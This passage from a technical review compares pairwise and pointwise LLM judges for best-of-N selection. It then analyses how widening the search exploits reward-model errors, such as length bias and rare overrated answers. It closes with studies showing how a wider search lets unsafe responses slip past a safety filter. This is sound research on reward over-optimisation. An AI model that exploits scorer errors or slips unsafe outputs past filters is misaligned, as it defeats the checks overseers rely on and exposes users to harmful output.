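The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and the 40 prompts can't be typical, because GPT-5's recovery from separate scores on them is almost four times its result on the 5,000 prompts. A larger analysis of four-way choices favoured comparisons by 51% to 21%, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons. The case for comparisons is therefore much stronger for two responses than for four.

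Other ways of breaking ties take less compute. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible mark. Suppose the judge gives one text an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. The most likely mark is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. The table shows each method's accuracy on RewardBench with or without written reasoning, whichever was higher.

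| Judge | Most likely mark | Average mark | Reading both texts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 71.0% |

For GPT-4o, averaging, which requires access to the judge's probabilities, closed about half the gap between separate scores and comparisons. The three smaller judges did better with averaged scores than with comparisons, perhaps because only a stronger model can make use of two texts at once.

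A program without that access can request each score several times and average the results. In a 500-prompt test by Landesberg, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averaging apparently broke most of those ties little better than random choice would have.

### Whether forced choices invent differences

Critics of comparisons say that a judge forced to choose will pick a winner even when the responses are equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored every response 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. For one pair, 56% did, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The average scores of the two responses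 differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

But repeated marks for the same response also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two single marks would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the errors were normally distributed, two single marks would rank a pair with a true gap of 0.36 correctly only about 66% of the time. A single comparison matched the most common verdict about 86% of the time, so by this rough calculation it was more repeatable than a choice based on one mark for each response.

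Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, and this experiment had no reference ratings to check them against. In Landesberg's tied pairs, where the reference ratings did differ, the comparisons were right far more often than chance. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested the opposite case, pairs of responses designed to be equally good, and found that judges comparing them still picked a winner, while separate scores were often identical.

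In a forced choice, an irrelevant feature can outweigh small real differences and decide the result. When distracting features such as an assertive tone were added in one study, head-to-head judgments changed much more often than the ranking from separate scores did. Coarse scores may be more stable partly because they are insensitive to small differences, including real ones.

Repeating the comparison helps but requires more calls to the judge. A majority of 11 comparisons matched Yagubyan's 50-vote result 95% of the time on average, but an eight-beam knockout with 11 comparisons per match would take 77 calls. Always taking the judge's most likely token requires fewer calls, and it cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

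### Agreement between judges, and the effect of order

Different judges may agree more about comparisons than about marks. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studies benchmarks that rank language models by their average result over many prompts. If judges favour different language models, adding prompts doesn't average the disagreement away. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can't exceed

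$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between language models and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that comes from judges favouring different ones. For comparisons the limit was 0.986. For marks out of 5 it was between 0.60 and 0.79 with a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with the six current ones. So better judges remove much of the difference. The measure also shows only that judges agree about whole language models. They could share a bias, or agree on the rankings and still pick the wrong response to a particular prompt.

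Anand's comparisons had a large position bias. Twelve language models each faced the same opponent on 24 prompts, with four judges reading the responses in both orders. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and in the worst case 25 points more often.

A single judge's position bias can also change direction depending on the texts it compares. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, GPT-5-mini compared pairs of solutions to problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. It chose the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written both, and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. A fixed correction can't account for this, so the program still has to ask the judge about each pair in both orders.

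In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) test most directly how much order bias reduces accuracy. They trained some judges to compare two responses and others to mark each response from 0 to 10, using the same 22,000 preference pairs. They counted a comparing judge as right only if it chose correctly in both orders, and a marking judge as right only if it gave the better response a higher mark. By that standard, the marking judges did as well as or better than the comparing judges in every case below.

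The standard underrates judges that flip their verdicts, because a program can settle a flip or a tie at random and be right half the time. The last column of the table therefore gives half credit for flips and ties.

| Test and judge size | Method | Strictly right | Flips or ties | Right with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8 billion | Comparing | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| PPE Correctness, 8 billion | Marking | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
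| PPE Correctness, 70 billion | Comparing | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| PPE Correctness, 70 billion | Marking | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8 billion | Comparing | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| JudgeBench, 8 billion | Marking | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70 billion | Comparing | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| JudgeBench, 70 billion | Marking | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

With half credit, separate scoring and head-to-head comparison are nearly equal on PPE Correctness, which uses questions with checkable answers. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, separate scoring is more accurate with the smaller judge and comparison is more accurate with the larger one. Order bias therefore lowers the accuracy of comparisons less than it appears to under the strict measure, but avoiding it doubles the number of calls.

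### How much the instructions matter

Some of the advantage of comparisons comes from vague marking instructions for the separate scores. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had the language model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. Their automatic scorer also used o3, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and took the median of five marks. The proofs it selected averaged 4.14 on the experts' marks, close to the 4.62 that perfect selection would achieve. It also selected better proofs than a knockout tournament or a tournament between all pairs.

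Without the reference solution and marking scheme, choosing by o3's separate marks led to much worse proofs. In another test, removing this material increased the average error from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and o3 overmarked weak proofs in particular. Someone trying to prove a new theorem has no reference solution to provide. Separate scoring also takes more calls than a knockout. Marking each of 16 proofs five times takes 80 calls, compared with 15 for a knockout and 120 for a tournament between all pairs.

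Anand found a similar effect when judges used the instructions written for MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, instead of a generic rubric. The MT-Bench instructions, which include a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some subjects, raised the limit on a single judge's reliability from 0.62 to 0.80.

Comparisons also matched human scores better than separate marks did in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), but the advantage lay in where the scores fell on the scale, and recalibration removed it. Such an advantage may not help with choosing a beam, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

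### Comparing one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* makes the comparisons more specific by having each judge consider one aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or calculation mistakes. Eight solutions enter a knockout, and five judges vote on each match. Each judge reads the two solutions in both orders and may declare no preference. If the order changes a judge's verdict, the program assigns that judge's vote at random. The solution with more votes advances, and the program breaks ties at random.

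The judges need no training. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged solutions by Gemini-3.1-Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged those by GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. The tests covered two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and two chess tasks, one requiring a legal move and the other a strong one. For the strong-move task, a chess program scored the moves in pawns.

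The tournament was best in 14 of the 15 combinations of test and language model. The exception was legal chess moves with Gemini-3.1-Pro, where taking the most common answer reached 99.0% and the tournament 98.7%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. The trained reward model led RewardBench 2. In the row for separate approvals, the same five aspect judges accept or reject each solution on its own, and the solution with the most approvals is chosen.

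| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Legal moves | Strong moves, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 1.87 |
| Trained reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% | 1.67 |
| Separate approvals by aspect | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% | 1.86 |
| General comparison, five votes | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% | 1.52 |
| Comparison by aspect | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 1.98 |

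The most informative row is the general comparison, which used the same tournament and number of calls as the full method but asked only which solution was better. It did worse than separate approvals in all five tests with GPT-5.2 and in four of five with Gemini-3.1-Pro, so reading two solutions together wasn't enough to make the method work. On AIME, separate approvals beat the general comparison by 8.7 points, and comparing solutions by aspect beat separate approvals by another 4.7.

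When judges had specific aspects to consider, comparing solutions beat approving them separately in all 15 combinations, and the lead was statistically significant in seven of the ten combinations the researchers tested for significance. But each approval is only a yes or a no, so five judges can give a solution only six different totals. Separate scores out of ten for each aspect would be a stronger baseline.

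For each aspect, the judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of sets of three solutions, meaning that the three verdicts fit a single ranking. Choosing by coin flip, without ties, would give 75%, so these rates are less impressive than they look. Eight solutions form 56 sets of three, so even a 95% rate leaves about three sets inconsistent.

The knockout still eliminated some good solutions. On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, comparing every pair instead raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7% but took four times as many matches. A perfect selector would have reached 80%. Accuracy also varied with the draw, ranging from 36.6% to 40.9% over five random draws on HMMT with GPT-5.2. The lowest result only equalled that of approving solutions separately.

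Head-to-head judging takes more computation than separate approvals. Seven matches with five judges and two orders require 70 calls with two solutions each, while separate approvals require 40 calls with one solution each. When solutions are long, the judges read about 3.5 times as much text, and this ratio approaches four as the number of candidates grows. The table doesn't show how well separate approvals would do with the same amount of computation.

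With head-to-head judgments, users can change what counts as better without retraining anything. Adding a judge for conciseness and giving it three votes shortened the chosen math solutions by 8% to 16%, and the number of correct answers fell by at most three.

### Comparisons against trained reward models

The case for replacing a trained reward model with a pairwise judge is weaker than the tie results suggest. In the same tests, the general comparison beat the trained reward model in three of ten cases, tied in one and lost in six. Comparisons by aspect beat it in all 15 cases, but they used general language models that wrote out their reasoning, while the reward model had 8 billion parameters and scored each solution directly. The written reasoning may account for as much of the difference as the comparison does.

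Whitehouse and colleagues report results for judges and reward models of more similar sizes. On PPE Correctness, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters got 61.2% of pairs right, and their pairwise judge of the same size got 59.2%. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored higher than a 27-billion-parameter reward model on that benchmark (72.9% to 66.7%) but lower on human preferences (66.3% to 68.3%). The reward models were trained on at least ten times as many preference pairs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the format.

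*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested separate scores from trained reward models and prompted judges in several languages. Scores shifted considerably with the language, but the order of the two responses in a pair stayed fairly stable. On chat responses in English, Russian and Italian, four trained reward models scored the better response at least as high as the worse one in 84% to 99% of pairs, compared with 76% to 94% for four prompted judges. Counting ties as successes probably inflates the prompted judges' results more, since they tie more often.

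### When to use each method

Head-to-head comparison is most promising when there are few finished texts, the judge is strong, its separate scores often tie, and there is no reference answer. It works better with specific questions than with a general request to pick the better text. Separate scores are better for a small judge, or when a good marking scheme or a well-matched trained reward model is available. They are also more practical with many candidates, as in beam search.

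These studies compared finished texts, so the accuracy of the comparisons may not carry over to prefixes. For example, the judges that Xie and colleagues used were poor at predicting which response would be better when they saw only the openings.

A program can also combine the methods by scoring every text and comparing only those that tie for first place. With 16 texts and a three-way tie, that takes 16 scoring calls and six comparison calls (three pairs, each in both orders). A full knockout in both orders takes 30 comparison calls, each processing two texts.

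## When a wider search makes the chosen text worse

Sampling more candidates raises the highest score among them, but the text with that score isn't necessarily better. In many experiments, true reward rises to a peak as the search widens, then falls. Whether it falls depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes, and ordinary random errors aren't enough to cause a fall.

### Why the top score overstates quality

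In the earlier example, true rewards and scoring errors both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate is more likely to get the highest score if its error is positive, and on average the error makes up half of that score.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average true reward of that text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
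| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between the columns grows as the search widens, but the true reward keeps rising too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for true rewards and errors that both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

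points of true reward. This fraction is never negative, so errors of this kind can make a wider search less rewarding than it looks but can't make it harmful.

### A search that helps and then hurts

A small number of badly overrated texts can change the result, as in the earlier example where 1% of texts were bad but scored above everything else. To weigh that harm against the benefit of searching, suppose the base model writes a right answer with probability 0.30, which scores 1, and an ordinary wrong answer with probability 0.69, which scores 0. The remaining 1% of its answers are wrong but score 10. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the candidates include at least one right answer and no overrated one. The probability of having no overrated answer is $0.99^N$, and the probability of having only ordinary wrong answers is $0.69^N$, so

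$$\text{accuracy}=0.99^N-0.69^N$$

| Candidates | Accuracy | Average top score | Average top score if overrated answers score 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 87% | 1.64 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 88% | 1.84 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 53% | 5.27 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 37% | 6.71 | 1.01 |

Accuracy peaks at ten candidates. From 120 candidates on, the search does worse than returning a single unselected answer.

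The last column shows why the problem can be hard to notice. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so an overrated answer does as much damage with a score of 1.01 as with a score of 10. A score of 10 would look suspicious, but an average of 1.01 looks like nearly perfect accuracy.

A better reward model changes the height of the peak more than its position. If only one answer in 1,000 is overrated, the best number of candidates rises from 10 to about 16, and peak accuracy rises from 88% to 98%. Accuracy also declines much more slowly after the peak and is still 90% with 100 candidates.

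The best N also depends on how hard the question is. If the base model is right only 3% of the time and 1% of its answers are overrated, accuracy peaks at 48% with about 45 candidates, compared with 24% for ten. On the easier question, going from ten candidates to 45 would lower accuracy from 88% to 64%.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives a limit on how many candidates a search should consider. The derivation assumes a pool of $n$ candidates with exactly one right one, whose true quality exceeds that of every wrong one by a gap $\Delta$. Each score adds independent bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The luckiest of the $n-1$ wrong candidates gets a bonus of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, while the right candidate has only one draw and gets no bonus on average. Setting the bonus equal to the gap gives the predicted limit:

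$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is 2.6 candidates if the gap equals the noise, 8.4 if the gap is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the scorer should therefore allow a much wider search.

The researchers compared two scorers for beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer favoured the continuations with the lowest perplexity, meaning those to which the base model assigned the highest probability per token. The other was a process reward model. At each step, a search with $k$ beams sampled $k$ continuations of each beam, giving $k^2$ candidates.

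| Base model and scorer | 1 beam | 2 beams | 3 beams | 4 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
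| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

When beams were scored by perplexity, widening the search did not improve accuracy for one base model and lowered it by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. When the process reward model scored them, widening the search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are less certain than the gains, because the standard errors for Llama and Mistral with four beams and perplexity were about three points.

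These results show that the scorer matters, but they don't test the formula, because the researchers didn't measure the gap or the noise. They inferred from the results that the limit was one beam for perplexity and at least four for the process reward model. Searches with the process reward model stopped at four beams, before reaching a turning point, because four beams took about a week of GPU time for each subject and random seed.

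### What the formula leaves out

Like the earlier table of viable prefixes and dead ends, the formula assumes the pool contains only one right candidate, however large it gets. As a real search widens, it samples more right candidates as well as more wrong ones.

Even under that assumption, exceeding the limit doesn't make selection worse than chance. In the table's case of 15 dead ends and a lead of twice the noise, the pool is almost double the predicted limit, but the viable prefix still scores highest 59% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The paper calls its limit conservative because several right candidates would make a wider search safer.

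Now suppose instead that each candidate is right with a fixed probability $p$, and keep the same bell-shaped noise for right and wrong candidates. If wrong candidates have true quality 0 and right ones $\Delta$, the odds that a candidate with score $s$ is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,(s-\Delta/2)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

These odds rise with the score. An added candidate replaces the current choice only if it scores higher, and a higher-scoring candidate is more likely to be right, so adding candidates never lowers accuracy. With $p=0.3$ and a gap equal to the noise, accuracy is 30% with one candidate, 41% with two, about 70% with 16 and about 84% with 100. The formula's stopping point would have been two candidates.

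Noise alone also can't explain accuracy below that of a single answer. If perplexity were unrelated to correctness, choosing by it would be like choosing at random, and accuracy would match that of a single answer. So if the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the most predictable continuations must have been worse than typical ones.

The paper's analysis of Mistral on biology questions doesn't settle this. In 44% of selections, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. The researchers compare these selections to coin flips, but choosing at random wouldn't have lowered accuracy. They also examined 25 questions that a single sample got right and the four-beam search got wrong, and the search's answers had consistently higher scores. We'd expect this of any search for high scores, including one that usually improves the answer.

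### Errors that can make accuracy fall

Real declines therefore point to errors that break the assumption of equal, bell-shaped noise. Very large errors, for example, may be much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, with the same 30% chance of a right answer and a gap equal to the noise's scale. A candidate that scores 1.6 is then right 53% of the time, but one that scores 10 is right only 35% of the time, because a score that high is almost entirely due to noise. As the search widens, accuracy rises and then falls back towards 30%.

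The chosen text's chance of being right can't fall below 30% if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for right and wrong texts. If the candidate with the most favorable error always won, the winner would be right 30% of the time. Adding the right candidates' lead to their scores can replace a wrong winner with a right one, but never the reverse.

Accuracy can therefore fall below that of a single answer only if the errors favour wrong texts. This can happen even when the errors average zero for both right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have true quality 1 and wrong answers have true quality 0, with zero-mean errors whose standard deviations are 0.5 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 1 is right 62% of the time, but an answer that scores 3 is right only 0.3% of the time, because right answers hardly ever score that high.

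When Huang and colleagues used the weakest reward model they tested to choose among 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem, its choices were less accurate than a single answer generated without selection. Long-tailed noise alone can't explain that result, so some kinds of wrong answer must have been especially likely to receive very high scores.

### How many turning points there can be

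If true reward rises and then falls only once, a developer can find the best N by testing a few values. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as selection gets stronger. It has two conditions on the selection rule:

- For any two scores, stronger selection must raise the probability of the higher one relative to the lower one.
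- The rate at which the logarithm of a score's probability changes with the strength of selection must be continuous and must increase with the score.

Best-of-N meets both conditions. The density of the winner's rank $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $N$ is $1/N+\log u$, which increases with $u$. The theorem allows four patterns as $N$ grows: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

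The theorem also requires the true reward to be bounded and non-negative, but otherwise allows it to depend on the score in any way. That is too general. Suppose that texts ranked between 40% and 80% by score are right, those between 80% and 99.9% are wrong, and the top 0.1% are right again. Texts below 40% are wrong. The conditions all hold, and the accuracy of best-of-N is

$$0.8^N-0.4^N+1-0.999^N$$

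| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Accuracy rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points.

The conclusion does hold for best-of-N with one more condition, that the average true reward at each score rank has at most one turning point itself. Write $r^\star(u)$ for that average. Integrating by parts gives the rate at which the expected true reward changes with $N$:

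$$\frac{d}{dN}\,\mathbb{E}[r^\star]=\int_0^1 \frac{dr^\star}{du}\;u^N(-\log u)\,du$$

If $r^\star$ rises up to some rank and falls beyond it, the integrand is positive below that rank and negative above it. A larger $N$ gives the higher ranks relatively more weight, so if the integral is negative at some $N$, it is also negative at every larger $N$.

This extra condition is plausible for a reward model that is reliable on ordinary texts and fails only near the top. But an average over many prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one, because the peaks can come at different values of N. HedgeTune, the calibration method described earlier, looks for a single turning point, so its users should also check a few widely spaced settings.

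### How much harm a small average error allows

Developers usually know a reward model's average error better than its errors on rare texts. Huang and colleagues prove how much best-of-N can lose for a given average error. They measure its regret, the amount by which its true reward falls short of that of a better selection rule. Let $\varepsilon$ be the square root of the mean squared error over the base model's texts. Up to a constant factor, regret is at most

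$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

if $N$ is large enough. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ measures how heavily the better rule relies on texts that the base model rarely writes. The first term shrinks as the search finds more good texts. The second grows as it finds more errors.

The second term's growth reflects a real limitation of best-of-N, not just a weakness of the proof. For any $\varepsilon$ up to one quarter and any $N$, Huang and colleagues construct a case where best-of-N's regret is at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains the square root. If all the error falls on a fraction $1/N$ of the texts, each of these can be misjudged by $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ without exceeding the allowed average. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $N=100$, the reward model can overrate 1% of texts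 by 0.5. One random text is overrated by only 0.005 on average, but 100 candidates include at least one overrated text 63% of the time. If the search picks an overrated text whenever there is one, the chosen text is overrated by about 0.32 on average.

The earlier example with wrong answers that score 1.01 fits this pattern. Its $\varepsilon$ is only about 0.1, yet best-of-100 picks a correct answer 37% of the time.

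Tuning $N$ doesn't fully solve the problem, because for any $N$ there are cases with error $\varepsilon$ where best-of-N has regret of at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With the right temperature, InferenceTimePessimism achieves regret proportional to $\varepsilon$, which Huang and colleagues prove is the best possible rate. For an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, the regret is at least 0.01 for best-of-N in those cases and 0.001 for InferenceTimePessimism.

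These lower bounds describe cases constructed to be difficult. They show that a small average error can't guarantee a safe search, but a typical reward model may not fail in this way.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements of over-optimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then selected responses with a small model and graded them with the large one.

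For best-of-N, the large model's grade followed a simple curve, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The grade peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to accurately predict the results for up to 60,000.

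Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, this curve turns down very slowly. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 candidates. A search with 60,000 would keep 93% of the peak gain, and the gain would disappear entirely only at about 200 billion. Searching past the peak in best-of-N would then mainly waste compute, with a much smaller loss of quality. The curve falls much faster in the earlier example with 1% overrated answers, so its shape depends on the reward model's errors.

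Larger reward models and more training data both raised the grades. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection because its ordinary responses were already better, but its grade peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also recognised that bell-shaped noise alone would produce a steady rise. They attributed the decline mainly to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They used the large reward model as a substitute for human judgment and trained the small models on its labels, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that the large and small models share.

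### Newer measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter grader and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak gain rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter.

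This formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest reward model. A formula using $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data can't clearly separate the two in that case. Both fit much better than a formula in which the gain grows with $M$ or its square root. Overall, more data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, no selection rule can gain more than

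$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. They recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. In best-of-N, divergence grows with $\log N$, so a reward model trained on more relevant comparisons should support a search with more candidates.

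The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. Its proof assumes a reward model that returns the exact expected true reward given the comparisons, so a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. A decline requires a reward model that uses its data less well than this ideal one.

Tests with checkable answers don't need a second reward model as grader. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 32 sampled responses to each prompt from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. On the programming test, MBPP-Plus, the accuracy of the chosen response rose and then fell for many reward models as the number of candidates increased to 32, so over-optimisation doesn't always require thousands of samples.

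The reward models' pairwise accuracy on the same test may explain this. When shown one correct and one incorrect program, a reward model with 340 billion parameters picked the correct one 49% of the time, and another with 7 billion parameters did so 44% of the time. The best model managed 74%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a large reward model isn't always reliable enough to guide a search.

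A machine translation program can choose among candidates with a learned quality metric, which then plays the same role as a reward model. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) that the metric used for the choice overstated the quality of the chosen translations, compared with human ratings. Other learned metrics overstated it too, probably because such metrics share some of their errors, so evaluating with a second metric doesn't fully solve the problem. Human raters scored translations higher when they were chosen with a combination of metrics rather than one. The inflated scores mean that the metrics exaggerated the improvement, not that selection made the translations worse.

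### Which errors a search finds

Length is the best-known example. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that learns to reward length without limit because longer answers were always better in its training data. Suppose that candidates average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, that quality improves up to 300 words and then declines, and that the score depends only on length. On average, the longest of four candidates has about 250 words, the longest of 25 has just under 300, and the longest of 1,000 has about 360. The reward model makes the same error in all three searches, but only the search over 1,000 candidates usually chooses a text longer than 300 words, where extra length lowers quality.

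Length can also correlate with quality without causing it. If well-informed writers tend to write more, a reward model can learn to favour length, even though padding an answer adds no information. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of mistake to weaken the benefit of selection, much as noise does, rather than reverse it.

In some tasks, length is misleading even when there are few candidates. On the programming test that Frick and colleagues used, a baseline that prefers the more verbose response picked the correct one only 31% of the time. On mathematics it did no better than chance. A reward model with the same preference would lose accuracy on programming with only two candidates to choose from, and testing it on mathematics would not reveal the problem.

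Correcting for length alone doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. Adding a length correction to the training changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones. These results concern training rather than choosing among candidates, but they suggest that a strong optimiser can exploit another weakness when one is corrected.

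Formatting, unusual style and flattery can also mislead reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* points out that rare misleading features tend to appear only at large N. A developer who tests a reward model on a handful of responses per prompt may never see them.

That paper proposes a training method that doesn't require listing the misleading features in advance. A language model rewrites a response to improve or damage one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and the researchers train the reward model to score the better version higher. They also pair two responses with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. Neither response answers that question, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and the researchers report consistent gains in best-of-N as N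 increased.

A wide search also samples more text unlike anything in the training data. The caution method described earlier lowers the scores of such text. In a step-by-step search, the same weaknesses can affect every choice, in addition to the pruning errors already discussed.

### Unsafe texts that pass a filter

Many systems filter out unsafe candidates before choosing the one with the highest score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that a wider search can make this filter much less effective. If the filter misses a few unsafe texts and the reward model tends to give them very high scores, the system becomes more likely to return one as the number of candidates grows.

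Their simplest example has three kinds of text. Safe texts that pass the filter make up 39% of the base model's output, and unsafe texts that pass make up 1%. The filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe texts have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the standard deviation of the scoring error is 0.2 for safe texts and 1.0 for unsafe ones. When at least one text passes, the program returns an unsafe text 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. The errors are bell-shaped and average zero for both kinds of text, so their unequal spread is enough to cause the failure.

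A more accurate filter can let a search consider more candidates before it is likely to return an unsafe text, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that one text in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above every safe text. A search with 3,000 candidates will then return an unsafe text about 95% of the time. If a better filter passes only a tenth as many of these texts, the search will reach the same rate at 30,000 candidates.

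The effect was much smaller with real language models, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to decide which were actually unsafe. The table shows how often the returned response was unsafe.

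| Selection | One candidate | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with the Beaver reward model | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Best-of-N with the Skywork reward model | 9.1% | 6.8% |

With one candidate there is nothing to rank, so the rate is the same for both reward models. The candidates, filter and safety labels were also the same, so only the ranking can explain the difference at 256 candidates.

The researchers separated cases where every response that passed the filter was unsafe from cases where an unsafe response outscored a safe one. At 256 candidates, the program had no safe response to choose in only 1.6% of cases. It chose an unsafe response over at least one safe alternative in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A wider search thus made it more likely that a safe response was available with both reward models, but Beaver too often ranked an unsafe one higher.

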